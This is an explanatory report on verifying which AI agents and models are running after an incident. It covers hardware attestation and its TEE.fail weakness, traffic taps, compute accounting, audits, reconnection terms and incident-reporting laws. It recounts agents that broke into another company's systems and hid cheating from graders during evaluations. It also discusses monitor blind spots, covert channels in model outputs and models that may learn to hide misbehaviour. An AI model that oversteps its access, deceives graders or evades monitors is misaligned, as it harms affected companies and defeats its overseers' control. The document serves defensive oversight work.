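*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's design from intercepted traffic between its parts, because NVIDIA discloses few details. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. The verifier follows five certificates from the chip to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any have been withdrawn. It then requests a report of 64 measurements and compares them with reference files for that version of the driver and firmware.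 The report covers the GPU's low-level software and settings, so a GPU could produce the same clean report with any model loaded.

Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses. The hardware encrypts the contents of commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves much of the surrounding information readable. An attacker who controls the host might be able to reorder, repeat or omit commands. The researchers could still read values from 1,042 hardware control fields in confidential mode, and asked NVIDIA why these remain accessible. They reported all their findings to the company.

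A TEE doesn't guarantee that a unit stays available, since whoever controls the host can switch it off. This helps containment because the operator can still stop the unit. But the TEE's encryption prevents a monitor on the host from reading the model's activity, so the operator has to build the monitor into the protected software and include it in the measurement.

### What the 2025 attacks changed

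In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they built a device from ordinary electronic parts for under $1,000 and used it to extract secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation signing keys from fully updated machines in trusted status. An attacker with these keys could also defeat NVIDIA's scheme and run AI workloads without any TEE protection. Researchers had published two other attacks on trusted hardware a few weeks earlier.

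According to SecurityWeek, the attack requires physical access because the device sits between the processor and its memory. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations.

A valid signature from a genuine, fully updated processor is therefore no longer enough to show that the processor is protecting the software. The relying party also has to know who could have had physical access to the machine. It can't rely on an update to fix this, and a revocation check catches only stolen keys that the manufacturer knows about. If the supplier accepts evidence from any genuine processor of a given type, someone with one stolen key may be able to sign false evidence for software running elsewhere.

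How much this matters depends on whom the supplier distrusts. An agent in cell 7 can't open a server and install a device, so attestation is still useful evidence that the agent hasn't replaced the approved software, provided it has no stolen key. But an operator can open its own servers and install one. *TEE.fail*, Georgia Tech's summary of the research, notes that TEEs are meant to reduce how much users must trust servers they don't control. A supplier that suspects the company of secretly running a cheaper or banned model is such a user, and it can no longer rely on attestation alone.

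Birkholz and colleagues had already recognised that physical possession matters, and suggest accepting only specific devices in secure premises. The supply company could rent servers in a data centre that its own staff cannot physically access. The supplier would then have to trust the data centre's owner, who probably has less reason to cheat on the company's behalf.

### Apple's published measurements

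Apple runs its larger AI models for users of its devices on a service called Private Cloud Compute. In the company's 2024 account of the design, *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device is the relying party. Apple publishes measurements of all the service's code in an append-only log, where nobody can remove an entry without detection. Before sending a request, the device checks the server's attested measurements against the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that match can read it.

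Outsiders can check the log's consistency, download the software and run a release on a Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging software to publish it. During that time, devices may use software that no outsider has examined, but Apple can't later hide that it approved the software.

Apple also inspects the hardware, taking high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. Staff check the server again when it reaches the data centre, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. To limit the harm from a compromised server, the user's device encrypts each request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it, and the system chooses that group without knowing who the user is.

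In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. Google Cloud describes the underlying software as an open-source stack it engineered with Apple. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the design does not rely solely on confidential computing. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the service's hardware. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust (the basic hardware that everything else relies on) from independent vendors.

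These measures would make one stolen key much less useful, since a forger would also need a second vendor's key and an entry in the ledger. The two roots are not fully independent if they sit in the same server, because someone with physical access might be able to attack both. Apple was still phasing in the protections when it announced them.

An agent service could adopt the published measurements and the ledger, but it shouldn't copy the whole design. Apple built its service for privacy, so the service deletes a user's data after each response and has no general-purpose logging. The supply company needs detailed records of what its agents did to carry out a scope audit after the next incident.

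### A supplier that accepts only approved units

Suppose a medical supplier agrees to take orders from cell 7 again. The supplier accepts requests only from six listed servers that have loaded an approved software image, an approved weights file and a list of three tools. The tools read stock, place orders and check deliveries. A small loader program inside the image hashes the weights file and the tool list before opening them, and the hardware includes these hashes in the signed evidence. If everything matches, the supplier releases a key that works for 15 minutes.

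The supplier can now check that live orders come from the exact combination of image, weights and tools that the company tested with the 3,000 trial orders in the resumption condition. A matching hash doesn't show that the combination is safe, so someone still has to judge the tests.

The operator could change the unit's behaviour without changing the image:

| Change | Why the image still matches | What the supplier needs |
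|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt tells agents to finish every order, even if a login fails | The unit fetches its prompt from a separate file | A hash of the prompt in the evidence |
| A new program on the tool server lets "place order" use any stored password | The tool list still has the same name and address | Separate attestation of the tool server |
| A new network rule lets the cell reach a 41st website | The firewall is a different machine | Evidence from the firewall, and tests from inside the cell |

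The prompt is worth hashing because instructions can greatly change how an agent behaves, as OpenAI's experiments with Codex showed. Hashing also lets the company keep the wording private, because an auditor can read and approve the text and the supplier needs only the hash.

Some existing products load settings separately from the software image. Anjuna's documentation for secure enclaves on AWS describes a key service that releases a key only to software with approved measurements. The software uses the key to decrypt a configuration file that it fetches at startup. Unless something else checks that file, a person with the right to replace it could change the settings without changing the software's measurements. Arm documents a scheme in which a service outside the protected machine examines the evidence and decides whether to release the startup data. If an auditor ran that service, the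 operator couldn't change the prompt on its own.

For the tool server, the company could have the loader demand attestation before it connects, so that the supplier has to check only cell 7. Apple's servers similarly check one another on behalf of a user's device, according to a copy of Apple's security guide published by ConductAtlas. Network rules are harder to prove. If the company moves them into the image, the measurement covers them, but an agent that takes control of the virtual machine could change them afterwards. The company would be safer keeping the outside firewall as well and obtaining separate evidence of its settings.

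Settings can also change after the check. The same contents list shows that staff can change some properties of Apple's servers while they are running. The supply company could require a restart for every change, or have the loader add each change to the next set of evidence. Even then, a change made just after a check could go unnoticed until the 15-minute key expires. Birkholz and colleagues accept that such a gap is always possible.

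Strict matching will sometimes block good orders too. A security patch changes the image's hash, so the supplier will reject the patched unit until it approves the new hash. During a routine update, the supplier can accept both hashes for a few days, but if the old version has a dangerous flaw, the supplier should remove the old hash at once.

### Four claims that need different evidence

After an incident, the company might tell the supplier that cell 7 is running the approved model in isolation and that the faulty version is out of use. That statement contains four claims, and attestation supports some of them much better than others.

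| Claim | What attestation can support | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This software was loaded | Most of the claim, if nobody has stolen the signing key | Published measurements, a list of servers and physical inspection |
| These weights were used | That an approved loader checked the weights file | Safe loading software, and repeat runs of sampled tasks |
| This unit had no other connection | Only the network settings inside the measured software | Network measurement, inspection of the cables and escape tests |
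| No restricted copy runs elsewhere | Almost nothing | An inventory of computers and copies, and control of the keys to the weights |

A hash of the weights file on disk does not prove which weights are in memory. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's design, mentions an attack in which the firm's researchers swapped a model's weights while the model was loading. The supplier therefore has to trust the loader to check the right file and load exactly what it checked.

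An auditor could get separate evidence by rerunning a sample of cell 7's tasks with the approved weights and comparing the outputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites recent work showing that a model can reproduce its outputs exactly if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. The company would also have to record the random seeds and other details of each run, as well as every response from a tool.

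The arithmetic is the same as for incidents in a staged trial. With 3,200 random checks, an auditor has a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports 0.1% of its records, which in cell 7 is 50 of the day's 50,000 tasks. If the company used a different model for just one task, the same checks would have only a 6.4% chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore provide good evidence that a company isn't regularly substituting models, but it is poor evidence that no single misuse occurred.

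### Measuring the connections

Cankaya and colleagues' main proposal, which addresses the third claim, is to attach a device to every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the content of all traffic and sends only the hashes to an auditor, while the operator stores the original data. The auditor can later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the corresponding data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator has altered the data, the hash won't match.

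The operator and the auditor don't need to trust the same processor. Optical splitters give each a copy of the light signal, so the auditor can check the device and the operator can confirm that only hashes go to the auditor. The device also rewrites each message's technical fields and evens out its timing, because an operator could hide information in either.

Model outputs can carry hidden information too. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past a check that reruns the work. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

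200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Cell 7 is far smaller. If each of its tasks sent out 20,000 tokens, the hidden capacity would be about 12.5 megabytes a day. That is much too slow for stealing a large model but more than enough for passwords. Exact reproduction of outputs would close most of this channel.

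The design still needs testing on real hardware. It also works only if the building has no other outside link, which someone has to confirm by physically inspecting the site. The device records traffic but does not block it. If OpenAI had used one in July, the agents could still have reached the internet, but investigators could have reliably checked the traffic records afterwards.

Taps at the edge of a data centre would also miss messages between cells 7 and 8 if both are in the same building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers taps inside the data centre, either on the connections between servers or on individual chips. Server connections carry around 100 gigabytes a second, while chip connections carry terabytes, so server connections are easier to tap but reveal less. Tapping them could be enough to catch messages between two cells on separate servers.

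### Looking for copies elsewhere

Attestation covers only the machines that take part in it, so a restricted checkpoint on a forgotten server can keep running while every listed server passes its checks. Even perfect evidence from OpenAI's other computers would not have revealed the last checkpoint that its staff overlooked in July.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes *compute accounting*, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Outsiders verify the register, partly by rerunning some of the work, and then calculate whether enough chip time is left over for a violation. According to the paper, this is difficult because rerunning the work requires a data centre that all sides trust.

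The method is also better at ruling out large training runs than small services. Suppose the supply company has 800 chips, which provide 576,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and an auditor verifies 97% of them. The remaining 17,280 chip-hours are too few for a training run that needs 200 chips all month, which would use 144,000 chip-hours. But if a restricted copy of the agent model needs eight chips, it uses 5,760 chip-hours a month, so three copies could run all month in the unverified time. To rule out even one full-time copy, the auditor would have to verify more than 99% of the chip-hours. The method doesn't cover computers that the company never declared, which Cankaya and colleagues also leave out of their design.

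The operator can reduce the problem by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to attested machines. Birkholz and colleagues describe this use of attestation for protecting valuable models. To withdraw a version, staff stop releasing its key and shut down the machines that already have it. A copy on a forgotten disk can't be run without the key. This works only if the operator encrypts the weights before an incident, because it can't recall an unencrypted copy that someone has already taken.

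The supplier should therefore not accept an unsupported promise that no restricted copy is running anywhere. The company can support a narrower statement that gives the computers it has declared, the share of their time that an auditor has verified, and every machine that has received the key.

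## What customers and trading partners can rely on

The medical supplier whose systems the agents entered can decide for itself whether to disconnect the supply company, keep trading with limits, or restore the previous connection. Hospitals that order through the agents have the same options, although staying disconnected usually hurts them more than it hurts the supplier.

Suppose the agents' orders earn the supplier $90,000 a month, and another intrusion would cost it $1,000,000. If full access carries a 10% chance of an intrusion that month, the supplier should expect to lose $10,000 overall. Now suppose it issues a login that can only place orders. It keeps $72,000 of the income, the chance of an intrusion falls to 2%, and the damage from one falls to $200,000. The expected result is

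72,000 − 0.02 × 200,000 = $68,000.

Full access is better than limited access only when the chance of an intrusion under full access is below about 1.9%, assuming the limits still reduce that chance by 80%. The supplier can therefore resume some trade on fairly weak evidence if the limits work. On the first day it should disconnect, because it doesn't know how the agents got in and so can't assume the limits will work.

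### What a partner needs to know

Before it reconnects, the supplier needs answers to four questions:

- Did the agents touch its data or credentials?
- Has the operator removed the cause?
- Which units are running again, and with what permissions?
- Who will tell it if the problem returns, and how quickly?

Early notices can rarely give customers and partners all the information they need. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company had closed the entry points, rebuilt the damaged machines and begun replacing its secrets, but was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity, and gave an address for questions.

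A customer could act on this notice the same day. But Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it, so it couldn't tell anyone whether the attacker had stopped. OpenAI's cyber evaluations ran for another three days.

On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had yet disclosed the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the investigation was continuing. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI, whose own update had seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's full technical report followed in August. Partners need dates to search their logs, so an operator should share the dates privately as soon as it has them, even if the public report takes weeks.

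### Ranking the evidence

The table below runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest for a partner deciding whether to reconnect after an incident.

| Evidence | What someone examined | Date it applies to | Who usually bears the loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate or audit report, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 | The operator's management system or general controls | A date or period that may have ended before the incident | The partner |
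| Operator's statement | Whatever the operator has investigated so far | The day of the statement | The partner, unless a contract makes the operator pay |
| Investigator's letter | The systems that the operator hired the investigator to check | The day of the last check | The partner, unless the letter allows it to rely on the findings |
| Independent review with access | Internal systems and records within an agreed scope | The version reviewed | The partner, since reviewers seldom accept liability to outsiders |
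| Technical indicators | The partner's own logs | As far back as complete logs go | The partner |
| Partner's own tests | The connection as it works now | The day of the test | The partner |

Certificates are the weakest evidence here because they describe the operator in general. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six to twelve months. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a certificate doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. If the supply company's SOC 2 period ended in June and its agents broke in during September, the report describes controls that may have failed since. Certificates are more useful for choosing a new partner than for deciding whether to reconnect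 to one after an incident.

Technical indicators are traces of an intrusion, such as network addresses, account names and file hashes. The supplier can look for them without trusting the company's conclusions, but it still depends on the company for a complete list. The supplier can also test whether an old password still works or whether the new login can open other customers' records, but these tests can't show whether the company has repaired its model.

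The best evidence therefore depends on the question. The supplier's logs are the best evidence of what agents did in the supplier's systems, but only someone with access to the company can judge whether the cause of the incident is gone. Remote attestation can add evidence of which software a restored cell has loaded.

Partners can sometimes test a repair themselves. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package-store software OpenAI uses, about a vulnerability. According to OpenAI, the two companies later reproduced the problems together and validated the patches. Because JFrog's engineers could test the repair on their own product, they could judge it much better than a customer who had only OpenAI's statement.

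In nearly every row, the partner bears the loss if the evidence is wrong. Better evidence makes a mistake less likely, but only a contract or a court is likely to shift the loss to someone else.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence

On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held evidence that the other could check. Responders at OpenAI had files that its agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face had records of an intrusion by an unknown attacker. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police.

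Two of the credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, which OpenAI took as a sign that the companies were possibly investigating the same incident. OpenAI was right to be cautious, because agents had also used publicly leaked credentials, which an unrelated attacker might have found too. The other two matches, the address of OpenAI's package store and the account that held the files, were stronger evidence because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use either.

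Suppose OpenAI initially saw a 10% chance that the incidents were the same, and that matching credentials were 20 times more likely if they were the same than if they were different. The matching credentials would raise the probability to about 69%. If the matching address and account together were 50 times more likely under the same comparison, the probability would rise to about 99%. This calculation treats the two steps as independent evidence, so it would overstate the probability if all the matches came from a single copied file.

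The supply company and its supplier can do the same, but each should record what it has found before seeing the other's evidence. If the supplier sees the company's list first, it may search only for those items or read too much into a vague resemblance. They can compare hashes of long, random credentials, which avoids sending a working password. This doesn't suit short account names, because anyone with a list of likely names could hash each one and look for a match.

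A match establishes that two incidents are connected, but not how far the intrusion went. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, OpenAI first stated that its models had breached Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face later found that network restrictions had kept the agents out of its main production database, although they had reached an internal one containing five datasets related to the evaluations. A passage from Hugging Face's report, quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, adds that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to the evaluation tasks, and that the only customer records they read were operational data about search queries.

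Hugging Face had better evidence than OpenAI of what the agents reached because it owned the databases and their logs. Its customers should therefore give more weight to its account on that question, and to OpenAI's account on whether the agents were still running.

### The METR and Redwood pilot

No one can tell from either company's logs how well OpenAI now monitors its agents. METR and Redwood examined that monitoring in a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026, separate from their investigation of the July attack. Their two researchers could read internal code and documentation and question some technical staff. The Straits Times reports that they worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

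According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, the researchers also estimated that the monitoring system could cover 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, which leaves 6% to 25% outside the system.

A monitor can also miss misbehaviour in the traffic it covers. If it caught 80% of the serious cases in that traffic, it would catch between 60% and 75% of all serious cases, assuming they were spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored traffic. The share would be lower if agents looked for unmonitored places to work. A company's statement that its monitors found nothing is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds. The estimate also applies only to OpenAI's internal use in July, when the company was still expanding the system, so a customer can't apply it to a public product or to the present.

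The public can check little of this work, because the reviewers published only a broad summary of their 61-page report and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, citing CNBC, reports that the pilot was never meant to provide full public transparency. In the investigation of the July attack, by contrast, METR could state that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text noted. Such a statement is very useful to anyone relying on a private review, and every public summary of one should include it.

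The evidence about repairs has a larger gap. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the investigation of the July attack excluded OpenAI's remediation, and the pilot's reviewers had not verified OpenAI's patches. A partner who asked whether OpenAI had removed the cause would get no independent answer from either project.

Evaluators still need deep access to a developer's internal systems, because outside testing before release can't determine whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better. In a June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. A customer who sees only clean test results faces the same uncertainty.

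### How much assurance an audit provides

Two reviews can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so customers know how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

| Level | Typical work | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of testing one system, mostly from outside, plus documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
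| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with internal logs, decision records and staff, including repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the samples, hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous access to all models and major decisions | Collusion, compromised monitoring or compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

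The paper's cost estimates are loose. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible.

The two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, differ mainly in whose evidence the auditor uses. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements, while at AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive. That check is very important after an incident, when a company may have several repaired versions of the model.

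The METR and Redwood pilot is hard to place in the scheme. It had access to internal code, which goes beyond the usual AAL-1 review, but it lasted only three weeks, covered one system and relied on OpenAI's word about the repairs. A customer should probably treat it as AAL-1 evidence. Apollo's four-month assessment of OpenAI's safety claims looks closer to AAL-2, although that will depend largely on what its team can verify.

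Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions stop being true. They recommend automated checks for changes and a new review after a major release or serious incident. For the supplier, a letter about cell 7 should lapse when the company changes the model or its tools, even if the letter is only a week old.

If 40 suppliers each paid for their own AAL-1 audit, they would spend at least $12 million in total. Sharing one audit would cost each supplier between $7,500 and $15,000, but a mistake in it would mislead all 40. Auditing a small agent service should cost less than auditing a frontier developer. If the supply company pays instead, the auditor may hesitate to upset its client. Brundage and colleagues require payment from another source at AAL-3, but a group of suppliers could also pay for a simpler audit themselves.

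### Change Healthcare

The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare shows what happens when partners ask for such evidence during a crisis. Change, one of the largest US clearinghouses for healthcare claims and payments, took its systems offline on 21 February. No AI system was at fault, but hospitals and insurers across the country had to decide when it was safe to reconnect.

Hospitals first had to decide whether to stay connected to systems the attack had not affected. On 24 February, the American Hospital Association (2024) advised each hospital to weigh the risk of staying connected against the business and clinical disruption of disconnecting. The next day it sent members technical indicators, so within four days hospitals could search their own networks, according to *AHA Advisories and Actions to Keep Members Informed*.

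Independent assurance took longer. The Nebraska Hospital Association reported that UnitedHealth Group, Change's owner, had promised third-party attestations with the claims software it planned to launch on 18 March. On 19 March, ACHP (2024) and three other insurers' associations told the US health secretary that reconnection required "strong, independent, and written attestation". A week later, CHIME (2024), which represents hospital technology executives, wrote that documents were now available on request but many providers didn't know about them. Its members also wanted to know how Change would throttle access, and whether they could be held liable if more vulnerabilities appeared after they reconnected.

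UnitedHealth Group said it rebuilt two of the restored services from clean backups and that several security companies scanned them. Bishop Fox tried to break into the parts that faced the internet. Mandiant, an incident-response company, scanned the servers again and cleared them before they went back into production. Customers could request documents from Bishop Fox, Mandiant and UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth also promised that no other service would return without several scans, outside monitoring, and clearance from Mandiant, Palo Alto Networks or both.

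This was much better than a general assurance, because partners could see who had checked what. But Bishop Fox's test did not cover internal systems. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Mandiant and Palo Alto had also helped to rebuild the login services, so the companies clearing the restored systems were partly judging their own work. A partner that wanted a more independent check could have asked for a tester with no role in the recovery.

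Services came back in order of urgency. SC Media reports that electronic prescriptions returned first, with payments planned from 15 March and medical claims from 18 March. Zenith's *EDI Services Restoration Update* (2024) reports that Zenith put its connection back into production on 27 March, five weeks after the shutdown, having tested it earlier that week. Few insurers had reconnected by then, so the connection was of limited use. Each partner had a reason to wait for the others, and an attestation that all of them accepted could have shortened the delay.

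Full recovery took far longer. KFF Health News' *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024) reports that the clearinghouse was restored in November. Even then, some functions, including pharmacy claims management, were not fully back, according to TechRadar's *Huge US healthcare payment network finally restored after ransomware attack*. In a survey cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *1 year later*, 60% of hospitals took between two weeks and three months to resume normal operations once Change's systems were running again.

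The question about data took the longest to answer. Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare reaches milestone in breach response* reports that Change had "substantially" finished identifying and notifying affected people only in January 2025, more than nine months after Zenith had reconnected. If partners had insisted on a complete answer about data before trading again, many would have run out of money first. It was more practical to require evidence that the restored system was clean and to continue investigating past data separately.

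Much of the loss fell on people who had no part in the security failure. A third of hospitals told the American Hospital Association that the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. UnitedHealth advanced more than $2 billion to providers, but Nixon Peabody (2025) describes litigation over the repayment terms as well as the security failures.

### Reconnecting in steps

The supplier can avoid some of these problems by reconnecting gradually, with evidence suited to each increase in access.

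| Step | What the supplier allows | What it needs first | What would reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | Orders by phone or through another service | Nothing | – |
| Test | A new login to a copy of the ordering site, with invented orders | Indicators and dates from the company, and a completed search of its own logs | Any attempt to use an old credential |
| Limited trade | Up to 50 repeat orders a day from cell 7, with staff approving large ones | A letter from an investigator on the cause and its repair, and successful tests | An attempt to open any other page or account |
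| Wider trade | More orders, then other permissions one at a time | A month of clean orders, and an independent check of the repair | A late notice, or a change to the agents without notice |

The new login should work only for cell 7. If another cell uses it, the supplier will know that the credential has leaked or that the company has broken the agreement. The supplier should disable the old credentials but keep recording attempts to use them, because an attempt may reveal an agent that the company missed.

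The supplier will gather evidence slowly on its own. At 50 orders a day, a month without failures gives it 1,500 orders, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 500 at 95% confidence. If cell 7 places 50 orders a day with each of the 40 suppliers, a month without failures gives them 60,000 orders in total, enough to rule out a rate above about 1 in 20,000. The suppliers should therefore agree to share their counts, including any incidents that the company disputes.

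A hospital would use the same steps but may have to start limited trade sooner. It can let agents suggest orders for its staff to place, so the agents stay useful without having its passwords.

### Terms to agree beforehand

During an outage, partners have little time to negotiate and may be desperate to reconnect. The main terms should already be in the contract:

- **Notice:** the company tells the supplier within 24 hours of suspecting that agents touched its systems or credentials, and names the person who will send updates.
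- **Content:** each notice gives the dates, accounts, addresses and credentials involved, and what the company doesn't yet know.
- **Changes:** the company gives notice before it changes the model, tools or permissions behind the connection.
- **Evidence:** both sides keep their logs for a year, and the investigator's letter allows the supplier to rely on it.
- **Disconnection:** either side may disconnect on suspicion without paying a penalty or breaching an uptime guarantee.
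- **Fallback:** the contract names another way to order, how long it must last, who pays for it and how anyone repays emergency advances.
- **Loss:** the company pays for damage that results from a false or outdated statement about a restored unit.

The notice period should start when a company suspects an incident, because confirming it can take weeks. OpenAI employees reportedly knew about the agents' activity on a German software wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it. Legal reporting duties may set other deadlines, but a supplier shouldn't depend on a regulator to pass on the details it needs for its logs.

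If the company had to pay the same harsh penalty for every incident, its managers would have a reason to delay calling something an incident. Charging more for late notice than for prompt notice gives them a reason to report early. But the company can't report incidents its monitors miss, so the supplier also needs its own alerts for unusual logins.

A small supplier may lack the power to demand any of this from a large AI company, or the money to sue if the company breaks its promises. It can still control the permissions on its own systems. It would do better to negotiate the rest through a trade association, as the health insurers did in 2024, and preferably before an incident.

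## What regulators can order and what evidence they can accept

The medical supplier can refuse the supply company's orders, but it can't make the company hand over its logs or stop serving the other 39 suppliers. A regulator may be able to do both. After an incident, it may have four separate powers:

- **Notification:** the operator must tell the regulator what happened.
- **Evidence:** the regulator can demand documents, logs or access for tests.
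- **Restriction:** the regulator can order the operator to limit or withdraw the system.
- **Return:** the regulator can set the terms on which the system comes back.

A law can give a regulator any of these powers without the others. A regulator that can only receive reports may learn that agents are still breaking into hospitals' accounts but be unable to stop them. If a regulator can withdraw a system but has no rules for returning it to service, neither the operator nor its customers know what would end the suspension.

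| Law | Deadline for notification | Evidence | Restriction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the widest harms | Documents, data and sometimes source code | Yes | No separate procedure, but a substantially changed system needs a new assessment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Documents, and the Commission's own evaluations | Yes | The Commission can make a provider's commitments binding |
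| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Summaries of risk assessments | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Summaries, and whatever later rules add | Not on safety grounds | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Summaries, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Not on safety grounds | No |

### The EU AI Act

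The European Union's AI Act grants more of these powers than the American state laws do, although many have yet to take effect. Its main reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products and in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

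The same article requires a provider to inform the authorities before making any investigative change to the system that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule concerns investigations, so it shouldn't prevent an operator from cutting off an agent that is still causing harm. But engineers who want to retrain the model or clear an agent's memory to see whether the fault disappears have to inform the regulator first, though they don't have to wait for permission.

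After receiving a report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Article 79 of the Act lets it require a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. Under Article 20, providers must also correct or withdraw a high-risk system that doesn't comply. The Act has no special procedure for returning such a system to service, but Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, and a major repair may well count as one. For many of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself, which makes it a weaker check.

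These rules will have little effect for some time because the amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Ordering hospital supplies probably isn't a high-risk use anyway, so the supply company might never have to report its agents' strange logins under Article 73. Laws on data breaches or network security could still apply.

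General-purpose models with what the Act calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, have separate rules. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) does not cover them, because their providers report to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. A voluntary code of practice gives more precise deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

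Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. Under Articles 91 to 93 it can request documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. This is the provision in the table closest to a resumption condition. For instance, the Commission could accept the return of a withdrawn model if the provider commits to keeping a dangerous tool switched off.

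The Commission probably could not have used these powers to stop the July attack on Hugging Face, because they apply to models on the European market and the model behind most of the attack was an internal research model.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws are narrower. They apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and many of the duties apply only if the company also has annual revenue above $500 million. The supply company trains no such model, so it would have no duties under these laws, whatever its agents did.

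California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". The term covers four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage;
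- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July attack doesn't fit the first three descriptions, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth might apply because some agents tried to hide their cheating from graders during a test of hacking skill, not of deception. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that fooling a grader isn't the same as subverting the company's monitoring, or that the episode didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The descriptions should clearly cover an attack by hundreds of agents on another company.

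Suppose the incident did qualify, and OpenAI knew enough to report it on 20 July, when it matched its findings with Hugging Face's. California would have required a report by 4 August, while a 72-hour rule like those New York and Illinois have adopted would have required one by 23 July.

California's reporting form has to include little that would help anyone judge a restart. The law requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't require the steps the developer took to contain the incident, the outside parties affected or the units that are running again. The public can't request the reports, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies for legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets.

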